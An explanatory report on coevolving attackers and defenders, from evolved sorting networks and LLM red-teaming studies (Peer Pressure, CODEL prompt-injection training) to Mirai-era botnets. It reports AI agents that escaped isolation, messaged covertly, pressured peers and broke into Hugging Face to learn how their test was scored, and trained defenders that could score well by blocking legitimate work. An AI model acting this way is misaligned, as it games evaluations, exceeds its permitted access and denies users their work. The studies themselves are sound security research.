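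At first only the sorting networks evolved, and each network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly. Most networks soon sorted most of the lists, so their scores barely differed, and evolution got stuck on mediocre designs. Hillis then let the test lists evolve too, as parasites that scored higher when the networks failed to sort them. The best resulting network used only one more comparison than the best one known.

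### Disengagement and other failures

Coevolution doesn't always help in this way. The two populations may cycle, which is a normal outcome in biology but a failure for an engineer who wants a better product. A population may also overspecialise, performing well only against its current opponents. Or the two sides may disengage, meaning one wins so completely that neither can learn.

In the invented example below, an attack succeeds if the attacker is stronger than the defender. An attacker's score is the percentage of the four defenders it beats.

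| Attacker's strength | Against defenders of strength 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Against 10, 12, 14 and 16 | Against 6, 12, 14 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Against the weakest set of defenders, selection favours stronger attackers. Against the strongest set, the attackers of strength 3 and strength 9 both score 0, so selection cannot favour either, even though the stronger one is close to its first success and the weaker one is far from it. The defenders also stop improving, because all four have perfect records.

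Phages in this position would run out of hosts, but an evolutionary algorithm usually keeps each population at a fixed size, so it goes on copying the losing attackers at random, and they may get worse. Putting one weaker defender back, as in the last column, is enough to restart selection. Another remedy is to reward the winning side most for beating many, but not all, of its opponents.

### Evolving teams in a simulated network

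Hemberg, Liu and colleagues at MIT applied coevolution to teams of cyber agents in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025). In their simulated network, one country tries to disrupt a server that another country needs for a mission. Five defending agents protect most of the network. Up to six attacking agents start from a contractor's undefended machine and gain new footholds when a simulated user opens a phishing email or uses a compromised service.

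Attackers can look for machines, exploit them and degrade their services. Defenders can monitor machines, restore them, set up decoys and block traffic. Whenever a user cannot work, the defenders lose points and the attackers gain them, even if the defenders caused the problem by blocking traffic. The defenders' best possible score is 0.

Hemberg and colleagues tried two kinds of controller for choosing an agent's next action. One is a table giving the probability of each action in each situation. The other is short Python code made of if-statements, which might choose one action if the agent has seen more than two connections and another if it hasn't. Agents with code controllers scored about ten times as high as those with tables.

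The researchers changed both kinds of controller by random mutation and also tried having a language model rewrite the code. Given a simple request, the model wrote code that called functions that did not exist. When the prompt included the rules of the programming language, the model made only trivial changes, and when asked for larger ones, it wrote code that made no sense. The results became reasonable only after the researchers told the model to consider itself a cybersecurity expert. In the end, 92 per cent of 4,552 rewrites by GPT-3.5 were valid, as were 99 per cent of 266 by a smaller model, Phi-4.

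Attackers that evolved through GPT-3.5's rewrites scored lower than those that evolved through random mutation, whether or not the defenders were evolving too. This is only weak evidence against the expectation that intelligently chosen changes will beat random ones, because GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026.

The researchers mainly compared evolving one side with evolving both. They ran each set-up six times, for at least 20 generations, with ten controllers in each population. When both sides evolved, every attacking controller met every defending one, making 100 pairings per generation. When only one side evolved, it faced a fixed opponent that chose its actions by preset probabilities.

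| Side that evolved | Result |
|---|---|
| Defenders only | The best defenders always reached the perfect score of 0 |
| Attackers only | The attackers kept improving |
| Both, with tables of continuous probabilities | The best defenders rarely reached 0 |
| Both, with tables limited to four probability values | Scores stayed level for several generations at a time |
| Both, with code | The scores of both sides showed signs of oscillation |

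In all the set-ups, coevolution lowered each side's peak scores, made its worst scores less extreme and caused its scores to fluctuate. The lower peaks do not mean that coevolution produced worse agents, because a defender that scores 0 against a fixed attacker may only have faced an easy test, as Hillis's networks did.

The fluctuations are harder to interpret because they could be cycling, noise, or escalation in which each side takes the lead in turn. Hemberg and colleagues plotted scores without the spread between the six runs, and with ten controllers per side, some ups and downs would arise by chance. They also did not test the evolved agents against outside opponents.

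### Measuring progress when both sides move

The algorithm in the MIT experiment always carried the best controller over to the next generation, yet the best score could still fall, because the opponents had changed. Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, used saved opponents to get round this. In their game, DefendIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of ten machines over 40 time steps. Each player decides in advance when to try to seize or keep each machine, and every attempt uses up part of a budget. The researchers ran two algorithms separately and saved the best attackers and defenders from each at regular intervals. They then rated the defenders in a population by

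max over x of [min over y of g(x, y)],

where x is a defender in the population, y is a saved attacker and g is the defender's payoff. In other words, they found each defender's worst result against any saved attacker and took the best of these. They rated attackers in the same way.

Suppose one defender earns 30, 28 and 9 points against three saved attackers, and another earns 20, 19 and 18. The first has the higher average, but the second is rated higher because its worst score is 18 rather than 9. Rating by worst score suits a defender that cannot choose its attackers. Including attackers from the other algorithm's run also matters, because a defender may have adapted to quirks of the attackers it evolved with.

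### Peer Pressure: attackers and defenders of code

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from a system for reviewing code. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe training language models at Amazon as attackers, which hide security flaws in changes to a program, and defenders, which try to detect them. The attacker receives a task, a place in the code and a known class of flaw. It must write a change that does the task and passes the program's tests but contains a flaw of that class. Software then runs the program in an isolated container to check whether the flaw can be exploited. In 30 per cent of cases the attacker must instead write a harmless change, and it earns a reward if the defenders wrongly flag that change.

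An attacker's reward is

R = F × (1 − q),

where F is 1 if the change works and is flawed or harmless as assigned, and 0 otherwise. The other term, q, is the average confidence of four defenders in the correct answer. Two attackers try each task, and each learns from the difference between its reward and the other's. If the defenders' average confidence is 0.68 for one attacker's change and 0.32 for the other's, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.68, so one attacker learns from a result of −0.36 and the other from +0.36. The difficulty of the task affects both equally and cancels out.

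This method can also disengage, because when neither attacker produces a working change, both score 0 and neither learns. After some preliminary training, 70 per cent of changes worked, so both attackers failed about 9 per cent of the time (0.3²). Without that training, only 6 per cent worked, so both failed about 88 per cent of the time (0.94²), and the defenders in those runs ended up no better than the untrained model.

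The system has four attackers and four defenders, each a small set of adjustments to the same underlying model. The two sides take turns learning, and each stays frozen while the other learns. Selection happens every 50 rounds, when the software replaces the weakest member of each side with a mutated copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. A run of 1,000 rounds therefore includes 20 replacements per side.

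### Why a single pair gets stuck

Pahwa and colleagues used populations because a single attacker and a single defender tend to settle on one strategy and then stop learning. A lone attacker that succeeds with a trick becomes more likely to use it again, so the defender practises mostly on that trick. Once the defender learns to catch it, the attacker has few other methods to fall back on. Its attempts then all earn similarly low rewards, and the defender sees nothing new.

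They also ran the system on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give harmful answers. A single attacker used about three of six families of tactics, while the population used more than five.

Having several attackers is not enough to keep them varied. The full system gives models credit for variety when it decides which one to remove. Without the removals and that credit, the four attackers on the code task grew alike, and the number of kinds of concealment in use fell from 5.4 to 3.2 out of six. Five of 12 runs collapsed, compared with one of 12 for the full system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in this direction about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence for the loss of variety is stronger than the evidence for more collapses.

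### Why the defender's reward misleads

Suppose the attacker has stopped improving and keeps using one trick. The defender catches it half the time, then 70 per cent of the time, then 95 per cent. The defender's reward rises just as it would if it were getting better at finding flaws in general. Testing the defender against past attackers and attackers from outside the contest can distinguish these two cases.

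The attackers kept improving. On the jailbreak task, their success against WildGuard, an existing filter that took no part in the training, rose from 12.4 to 27.8 per cent. On the code task, their success against the original defenders rose from 19 to 37 per cent, while their success against the current defenders stayed around 14 per cent, which by itself would have looked like no progress on either side.

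The researchers also ran what biologists would call a time-shift test on the jailbreak task:

| Attackers from | Defenders from | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | A quarter of the way through | 38.2 |
| End of training | Halfway through | 31.5 |
| End of training | End of training | 9.3 |
| Halfway through | End of training | 6.4 |
| A quarter of the way through | End of training | 5.1 |

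Late attackers easily beat early defenders, and early attackers did badly against late defenders, as expected under escalation. The pattern was the same in the code task, where late attackers succeeded about 38 per cent of the time against early defenders, and early attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time against late defenders. There was also some specialisation, since some attackers did better against particular defenders than chance would explain. A cycle much longer than the training run would look the same as escalation, but there is no other evidence of one.

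The defenders improved more in the application they trained on than in four they had never seen. The contest raised their accuracy in judging changes from 74.0 to 87.0 per cent in the familiar application, but only from 59.3 to 64.8 per cent in the others. These figures average the accuracy on flawed and harmless changes, so guessing would give 50 per cent. SBW25's phages specialised even more narrowly than the defenders did.

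### An oscillation that was probably chance

In a smaller trial, Pahwa and colleagues did not change the models' weights but let each side keep written notes on what had worked. Over 36 rounds, the attacker got its flaws past the defender in 2 of 6 attempts, then 5 of 7, then 2 of 7. The researchers calculated that an attacker that never adapted would produce swings at least this large 28 per cent of the time, so the results are only weak evidence of a cycle in which the defender caught up after the attacker's run of success.

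The attacker's notes are slightly better evidence that it was responding to the defender. The attacker discarded notes in rounds 8 and 10, while the defender was catching most of its flaws. This evidence is still weak, because the software counted each loss against every note in the attacker's prompt, so notes were likely to be discarded whenever the attacker was losing. The MIT team's oscillations need the same kind of check before anyone can call them cycling.

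### Does the opponent have to adapt?

Pahwa and colleagues tested whether the contest itself helped by training defenders against attackers that never changed. The table shows how accurately defenders from different versions of the system judged code from the four unfamiliar applications.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Preliminary training only | 59.3 |
| Defenders adapt, attackers frozen | 60.8 |
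| One attacker and one defender, both adapting | 61.4 |
| Both populations adapt, without comparing rivals on the same task | 62.5 |
| Both populations adapt, without removals or credit for variety | 63.6 |
| Full system | 64.8 |

Defenders trained against frozen attackers gained 1.5 points over preliminary training, compared with 5.5 for the full system. The paper's conclusion that the gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent" is therefore slightly overstated, but most of the gain did depend on attackers that adapted. A single adapting pair did barely better than defenders facing frozen attackers, however, so adaptation alone wasn't enough. Comparing rivals on the same task added 2.3 points, more than the removals and the credit for variety did, so much of the full system's advantage came from clearer feedback.

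Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, tested the same question on a different problem. They trained an AI agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads while working for a user. In each round, a search program looked for hidden instructions that the agent still obeyed, and the agent then trained on its failures. The researchers also froze each side in turn:

| Side that adapted | Successful attacks in the first round (%) | In the last round (%) |
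|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4 | 3.2 |
| Defender only | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Attacker only | 27.3 | 66.2 |

The defender trained against fixed attacks did best against the opponents it faced in training. Attack success fell to 4.5 per cent within three rounds, which left little more to learn. In the main test, however, 9.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against this defender, compared with 4.2 per cent against the one trained against a changing attacker. This is another example of a misleading reward, and here the attacker definitely did not change.

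When both sides adapted, the defender came close to winning outright, so the contest may have been heading for disengagement. But the 3.2 per cent attack success rate probably understates the remaining danger. Yang and colleagues had not trained with two other collections of attacks, which adjust to whatever defence they face, and 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of these succeeded against the same defender. A company that tests a defence only against the attacker it trained with will probably see a similar gap between its test results and the defence's performance against other attacks.

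### Patterns that the designs allowed

Conditions in Peer Pressure favoured escalation. The two sides met in every round, like bacteria and phages in shaken bottles, and an attacker lost little by learning another way to hide a flaw. Defenders, however, could catch more flaws only by raising more false alarms. At one setting they caught 84 per cent of flawed changes and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones. If only one change in twenty were flawed, about 69 per cent of their alarms would be false. This trade-off might eventually slow the escalation, as a similar one did in SBW25, but 20 replacements may have been too few for that to happen.

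Cycling had less chance to appear because the training could include saved opponents from earlier rounds. A defender that stopped detecting an old attack might soon face it again and lose to it.

The system produced variety only while its designers rewarded it. Without that reward, attackers that had started as copies of one another stayed similar. This is what the lambda experiments would lead us to expect, since all the attackers faced the same tasks. Neither side could die out, because the software kept both populations at four.

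None of the three security studies reports a strategy that surprised its designers the way parasites surprised Ray in Tierra. The closest case is in Peer Pressure, which drew its list of six kinds of concealment from an earlier trial of a stronger model. The researchers had asked that model to hide flaws, but it came up with the tactics itself. The attackers in Peer Pressure could not invent new classes of flaw, because the software rewarded only those it already had a check for. All three studies were breeder scenarios, and their designers tried to remove shortcuts in advance.

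A recurring shortcut for defenders was to avoid most losses by stopping legitimate work along with the attacks. To discourage this, Hemberg and colleagues penalised defenders whenever users could not work, Pahwa and colleagues limited false alarms, and Yang and colleagues rewarded their agent for making progress on the user's task. Without that reward, the share of cases in which Yang and colleagues' agent both resisted the attack and finished the task fell from 83 to 49 per cent.

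Under the scoring used in the trial with written notes, a defender that rejected every change would have beaten the attacker by 40 points to 32. The actual defender tried to tell good changes from bad and lost by 34 to 35. It did not find the higher-scoring strategy in 36 rounds, but an operator who bred defending agents by that score for longer might well end up with one that blocked everything, although nobody had asked for it.

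## Malware competing for the same devices

Defences that disrupt the people they protect also occur outside the laboratory. In August 2003, Blaster began spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Blaster was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. At first it doubled in number every nine minutes, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). About a week after Blaster appeared, another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for other machines to infect. Its author had programmed it to remove itself once 2004 began.

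Welchia's author apparently meant to help, but the worm sent out so many probes in search of new machines that it clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The trouble required no evolution, only many identical copies probing at once. A single copy's probes would have been harmless. Even without variation or selection, a population of cyber agents could likewise do something its designer never wanted.

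Blaster and Welchia competed for the same machines, but Welchia also patched them, which left fewer for either worm to infect. A longer contest needs targets that keep becoming available again, as cheap household devices did.

### Mirai and the turf war

The Mirai malware, which appeared in August 2016, took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying factory passwords that the owners had never changed. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. A network of hijacked devices under one operator is called a botnet, and each device in it is a bot.

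Antonakakis and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling about every 75 minutes. The number of infected devices then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Mirai ran only in a device's working memory. Restarting the device removed Mirai but left the same weak password in place, so the next attacker to find the device could infect it. Mirai was therefore designed to keep rivals out while it was running. By 29 September 2016, it was shutting down other malware on the devices it entered.

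The next day, Mirai's source code appeared on a hacker forum, so anyone could run a copy. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. The original botnet was the largest until mid-October, when newer ones overtook it. Dale Drew, chief security officer of the network company Level 3, described a "turf war" over devices, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*. Some operators attacked one another directly. Of the 484 control server addresses that sent attack orders, 47 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

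### How rivals displaced one another

The best evidence on which strains of malware took devices from which others comes from early 2018. In a study first published as *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* (2020) and described in Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), Griffioen and Christian Doerr set up 7,500 decoys that looked like vulnerable household devices and recorded 300 million break-in attempts over six weeks. The attempts came from about 204,000 infected devices running 39 variants of Mirai. A flaw in how Mirai generated random numbers let the researchers work out when each infection had begun. Nearly all the variants had inherited this flaw along with the code, so it served much like a genetic marker.

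In 88.5 per cent of new infections, the device had been infected before. About 28,000 devices, or one in seven, passed from one variant to another at least once during the study. Most were reinfected by the variant that had just lost them. Devices that returned to the same variant did so after an hour and a half on average, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that operators watched for bots that dropped out and used the recorded passwords to get back in, but they could not confirm this from outside.

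Larger botnets also retook devices sooner. The correlation between a botnet's size and the time it needed was −0.5. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so size explains a quarter of the variation between variants, not half as the thesis says.

Nor does being large, by itself, make a botnet's share grow. A botnet with four times as many bots finds four times as many free devices, but it also loses four times as many to restarts. What does change the shares is a difference in how well each bot does. In this invented example, two botnets compete for 100,000 devices, and botnet A is slightly less likely to crash the devices it holds:

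| | Botnet A | Botnet B |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the morning | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Lost to restarts | 6,400 (8 per cent) | 2,000 (10 per cent) |
| Gained from the 8,400 free devices | 6,720 | 1,680 |
| Devices in the evening | 80,320 | 19,680 |

If this continues, botnet B's share falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent in about 160 days. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. When two types depend on the same resource in the same way, the one with even a slight advantage eventually displaces the other.

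### Why one variant did not take everything

Competitive exclusion requires rivals to target the same devices and be equally able to exploit them, and Mirai's variants did not meet these conditions. On one internet provider's network, the variants MASUTA and MIORI lasted only 32 and 106 minutes on average before the device restarted. Hajime, a rival botnet with a different design, lasted about nine times the average for that network. Griffioen and Doerr conclude that malware often crashed the devices it ran on, and that the malware responsible varied with the kind of device.

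Variants also specialised by country. MASUTA's botnet started one day with 810 devices and gained 2,645 in Vietnam that day, after its operator added one factory password, used by an old video recorder. Another variant, AKUMA, did best in Japan. Its list included the password of a mobile router popular there.

Malware that targeted more kinds of device was less likely to get into each one. Mirai made only ten guesses per attempt, chosen at random from a list of 62 combinations of username and password. If exactly one combination works on a device, the chance that an attempt includes it is 10 in 62, or 16 per cent. Doubling the list to 124 lets the malware into new kinds of device but halves its chance of getting into each of the old ones to 8 per cent. Operators could avoid this trade-off by using different lists on different networks, and Griffioen and Doerr saw devices infected with the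 same variant do so.

Different networks favoured different variants, and getting better at attacking one kind of device made a variant worse at attacking others. Phage lambda split into two types under similar conditions. An attack program can therefore do worse by targeting more kinds of device, even though storing another password takes almost no space. The limit was the number of guesses, and a cyber agent that identifies a device before choosing how to attack it would largely avoid that limit.

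However, six weeks is too short to show that the variants would have lasted. Some rose and fell within days, and the larger a botnet was, the more likely it was to shrink. Operators could also restart a botnet that was dying out, and phages have no equivalent.

### Inheritance through published code

Mirai's variants had inheritance in Lewontin's sense, because each operator started from the published code and left most of it unchanged. Most variants also inherited an oversight in how Mirai shut out rivals. It left some devices open to further infection, and 8.9 per cent of infected devices had more than one variant running at once. The operators behind MASUTA and SORA seem to have noticed and fixed the oversight, since Griffioen and Doerr found no rivals on devices infected with either variant.

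Rival botnets also picked up traits from each other, much as bacteria pick up genes from their neighbours. Griffioen and Doerr traced which variant first used each new password and which used it later. Small botnets copied heavily from others, while the two largest mostly relied on passwords they had introduced themselves. Hajime started using one attack method about a month after Mirai did.

Nearly all the variation came from people. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 48 different password lists among about a thousand samples, and the changes were deliberate. These changes did not reliably bring success. One botnet kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of 33 by traffic to its control servers, while the top-ranked botnet showed no sign of having changed. Griffioen's thesis reports "a surprising lack of sophistication and evolution" among the attackers it studied.

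One reason may be that the defenders seldom responded. Most owners of a hijacked camera never knew it was infected and had no easy way to update it. When a defender did respond, the effect was large. In late November 2016 a new variant spread through a flaw in home routers, bringing Mirai to its peak of 600,000 infected devices. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service, soon patched its routers. Within two weeks, infections in the European networks where the variant had spread had fallen nearly to their earlier levels. This resembles the early contests between *E. coli* B and its phages, in which a single resistant type ended the contest. By Dennehy's definition, most of the contest over household devices was not antagonistic coevolution, because the defenders barely changed. The coevolution that did occur was mainly among the attackers, which copied from and shut out one another.

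### Hajime and BrickerBot

Some malware authors said they were competing for devices to protect them. Hajime appeared in the autumn of 2016 and targeted many of the same devices as Mirai. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, found that Hajime blocked several of rivals' routes into a device as soon as it entered. Its bots passed updates among themselves, so there was no central server for the authorities to seize. By the time of the study, Hajime had launched no attacks, and its author claimed in messages to the bots to be securing the devices.

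Any protection Hajime gave a device was brief. In early 2018 the botnet had about 40,000 bots at any one time, and half of them lasted no more than about five hours. It kept its size only by constantly reinfecting devices. Its author could also have used it for attacks at any time, because an update to Hajime's core program reached nearly all the bots within a day.

The size of the Hajime botnet depended heavily on the abilities its author added. On 8 May 2018, the author added the ability to infect a new kind of router through flaws that researchers had published ten days earlier. The botnet reached its highest count, 95,746 bots, 31 hours later. An earlier addition had nearly doubled its size overnight. Such a population can stay level for months and then jump when one person adds one ability, which makes its future growth hard to predict from its past growth.

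BrickerBot, which security researchers described in 2017, kept other malware from using devices by overwriting their storage, which permanently disabled many of them. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, said this was meant to force manufacturers and owners to deal with insecure devices, and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million, an unverified figure.

BrickerBot disabled the devices it entered, a behaviour that natural selection would not be expected to produce. A disabled device cannot infect others, so if programs spread only from the devices they infected, those that left devices working would soon outnumber BrickerBot. It persisted because its author kept running it from other machines. The author plainly intended to disable the devices, though an observer who saw only the results might have blamed escalating competition between malware programs.

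### What the other authors did not intend

Mirai's developers also shut out rivals deliberately, by writing code to do it, but several of the malware's other effects were unintended. In October 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues examined the attack orders and found that the targets included PlayStation's servers and other gaming systems. They concluded that the operator probably meant to attack gaming companies and disrupted the other services by accident.

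The outage at Deutsche Telekom was probably also an accident, because an operator who wants working bots gains nothing by knocking routers offline. The crashes that Griffioen and Doerr noticed were probably accidents too, since each one freed the device for a competitor and so hurt the operator as well as the owner.

None of these accidents required a population to evolve a new behaviour. Dyn's failure caused harm because many companies depended on its network, and the crashes happened because code ran on hardware its developers had not tested. Competition contributed by giving operators a reason to spread their malware quickly to unfamiliar devices. But these cases offer little support for the idea that competition among programs will produce harmful behaviour by itself, as it did when parasites appeared in Tierra. Unlike Tierra's programs, Mirai's bots ran exact copies of the code until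 a person changed it.

### A botnet without an operator

Researchers disagree about whether such a population could survive without people. Griffioen and Doerr argue that Mirai and its variants would have died out if operators had not kept launching new infections. In their data, about 27,200 devices a day became infected and about 26,800 recovered. They estimated that each infection led to 1.0033 others on average, barely more than the one needed to replace it. At that rate, the number of infections would take about 210 rounds to double.

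The estimate of about one new infection for each old one is weak evidence that the malware could rebound from a loss, because any infection that has stopped growing spreads at about that rate. Measles did too in large cities before vaccination, when most people it reached were already immune. A better test is to remove the operators and see whether the malware still recovers from losses.

Something like that test has since happened with Mozi, another botnet of household devices that, like Hajime, had no central server. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that shut down the malware on the devices it reached. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports about 12,500 infected devices on an average day in 2025. Earlier studies had found roughly 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and 17,000 in 2022. Because the studies used different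 methods, their figures cannot show how many infections the update removed, but Mozi was still spreading more than a year later with no sign of its maintainers.

Mozi therefore comes closer to the ecosystem scenario than anything else in this contest. Its copies spread by their own success, without anyone choosing among them. But it has hardly evolved. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions in circulation, but Mozi was still getting into devices through the same old flaws. It has reproduction and inheritance but little useful variation, because exact copying produces no mutants and its developers have stopped changing it. An AI agent that could copy itself and rewrite its own methods would not have that limit.

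### What AI agents could change

AI agents can now carry out much of an attack themselves, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, but attackers have little reason to look for new methods while the old ones still work. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that attackers still widely exploit factory passwords, nearly ten years after the release of Mirai's code. If defenders close off the familiar routes, attackers will gain more from finding new ones, so the methods that AI agents use against weak defences are a poor guide to what they would do against better ones.

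Making attacks faster and less resource-intensive matters even if the attacks are not new. Hajime's author took ten days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, and a capable agent might need much less time. If each attempt takes fewer resources, attackers can also try networks that were not worth the trouble before, which raises the encounter rate. In the phage experiments, more frequent encounters favoured escalation, but only because the bacteria evolved too. If defenders do nothing, more frequent encounters just lead to more break-ins.

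Evidence that AI-run attackers and defenders were adapting to one another would have to show attackers changing their methods after a defence improved, and the defence then changing in response. More attacks by familiar methods would not show this. A time-shift test on saved versions of both sides would be stronger evidence. The botnet studies came close to having a record of the attackers' changes, because decoys had collected dated samples of their code. But a decoy that captures only network traffic would miss most of what makes up an AI agent.

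## Agent populations in 2026: collective behaviour, self-copying and the dispute over evolution

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. This is the clearest case so far of a population of cyber agents doing something that no operator wanted, so it is a good case for examining whether evolution is needed to explain such behaviour.

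### A crowd without descendants

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. They pooled their efforts, and the main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

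More than 50 agents joined the shared message board within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, although they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This percentage is an estimate, because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI models that often made mistakes.

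Of the three routes to unintended behaviour (selection, learning and communication), communication fits best. Agents took up the attack within hours of reading about it, and nobody had to copy an agent for the habit to spread. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection did not hold for the agents themselves, though they came closer to holding for the techniques that the agents shared:

| Condition | The agents | The techniques they shared |
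|---|---|---|
| Variation | Several models, many tasks | Successive versions of the same technique |
| Unequal numbers of successors | No agent left any | Some techniques spread further than others |
| Inheritance | None, as there were no offspring | Agents reused and altered what others had posted |

One agent became known as the successor to the agent that had founded the board, and it took over much of the organising. OpenAI had launched it separately, so it was not the founder's offspring, though it received the founder's notes.

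The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and shrank when their runs ended. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity then fell, partly because the attack had produced little the agents could use. The Mozi botnet, by contrast, kept spreading without its maintainers.

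The shared techniques could outlast the agents. One technique went through increasingly sophisticated versions, and about 7 per cent of the agents in the transcripts eventually used it. Agents that arrived late could start from what earlier ones had posted, and those that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly. An operator who stops a misbehaving group of agents but leaves their messages in place may therefore see the next group take up the same work. However, the agents chose techniques by reading and reasoning about them, so the process was more like people borrowing one another's ideas than bacteria competing in a flask.

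Selection or learning may still have played a part before July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If using the boards raised their scores, training would have strengthened the behaviour, and every later copy of the model would have inherited it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving copies of the model saved before and after May the same chance to communicate, then comparing how many in each group use it.

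### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. Some agents volunteered, and others with little budget left agreed after recruiter agents approached them and sometimes pressured them. In some cases the participating agent's run broke down or ended, while the group gained useful information.

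Biologists would find this puzzling, because selection normally works against individuals that give up their own success for others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that altruism can evolve when it benefits genetic relatives or when the helper gets something in return. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that these conditions are unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and eager to dominate.

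The July agents helped one another anyway. Many ran on the same model and so were nearly clones, but kinship cannot have favoured helpfulness during the incident, because none of them reproduced. A simpler explanation is that they had little to lose by helping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2 per cent chance left of completing its own task, and that a risky experiment has a 5 per cent chance of producing a cheat that would help 300 others. The agent gives up 0.02 expected successes and the group gains 15. It would take that risk even if it valued another agent's success at only a five-hundredth of its own.

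The harm in July thus came from agents cooperating against the wishes of the people who ran them. Selfish agents might have done less damage, since none would have risked its own task to help the others. A developer who checks only whether an agent protects its own existence would miss this kind of failure.

### Selfishness that spreads through people's choices

Selfishness can spread when users copy what worked for others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that combined one of three language models with one of two attitudes, selfish or collective. The researchers had each model write strategies for three games, first in words and then as code, producing 9,216 strategies in all. The code then played the games, which let the researchers run large groups without calling a language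 model at every move.

In the first game, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the second, everyone gains if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. All three tempt players to let others make the sacrifice. In the first game, a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Yet each player ends up with two units if everyone contributes and only one if nobody does.

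After each set of games, every user compares results with one other user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. If the other user scored higher by Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Users with equal scores copy each other half the time, and the largest possible gap in scores raises the chance only to 73 per cent. But if selfish assistants always scored just 0.1 more than the others, their share would rise from 50 to 90 per cent in about 44 generations, ignoring mutation and chance. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations, with welfare scaled so that 0 is the worst possible total for the group and 100 the best.

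| Game | Players per group | Users with collective assistants (%) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 4 | 40 | 65 |
| Shared fund | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18 | 57 |
| Preventing a disaster | 64 | 9 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56 | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19 | 15 |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them happened to contain only collective assistants, which did well together and so attracted imitators. When half of all assistants are collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective ones. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

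This process meets Lewontin's conditions, but people do all the copying. Each user copies whatever seems to benefit them, and the combined result is bad for nearly everyone. Human control over copying therefore does not guarantee an outcome that people want.

The simulation leaves out a lot. The researchers asked directly for selfish strategies, users cared only about payoffs, and the assistants, unlike the July agents, could not communicate. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured success, although larger groups carried more risk at every strength the researchers tried. Real assistants can also cause collective harm without any selection. Willis and colleagues mention AI companies' web crawlers that competed to download training data and accidentally took down small code-hosting sites.

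Attackers who know about the same unpatched flaw share a resource much like the one in the third game. An operator who uses the flaw sparingly may keep defenders from noticing it, but a rival may use it heavily. If operators copy whichever agents made the most money last month, heavy use should spread and the flaw should become useless sooner. Defenders would suffer more break-ins at first but learn of the flaw earlier. Defenders also share a resource, the reports they exchange about attacks. A company that copies the cheapest defending agent may get one that reads other companies' reports but never writes any.

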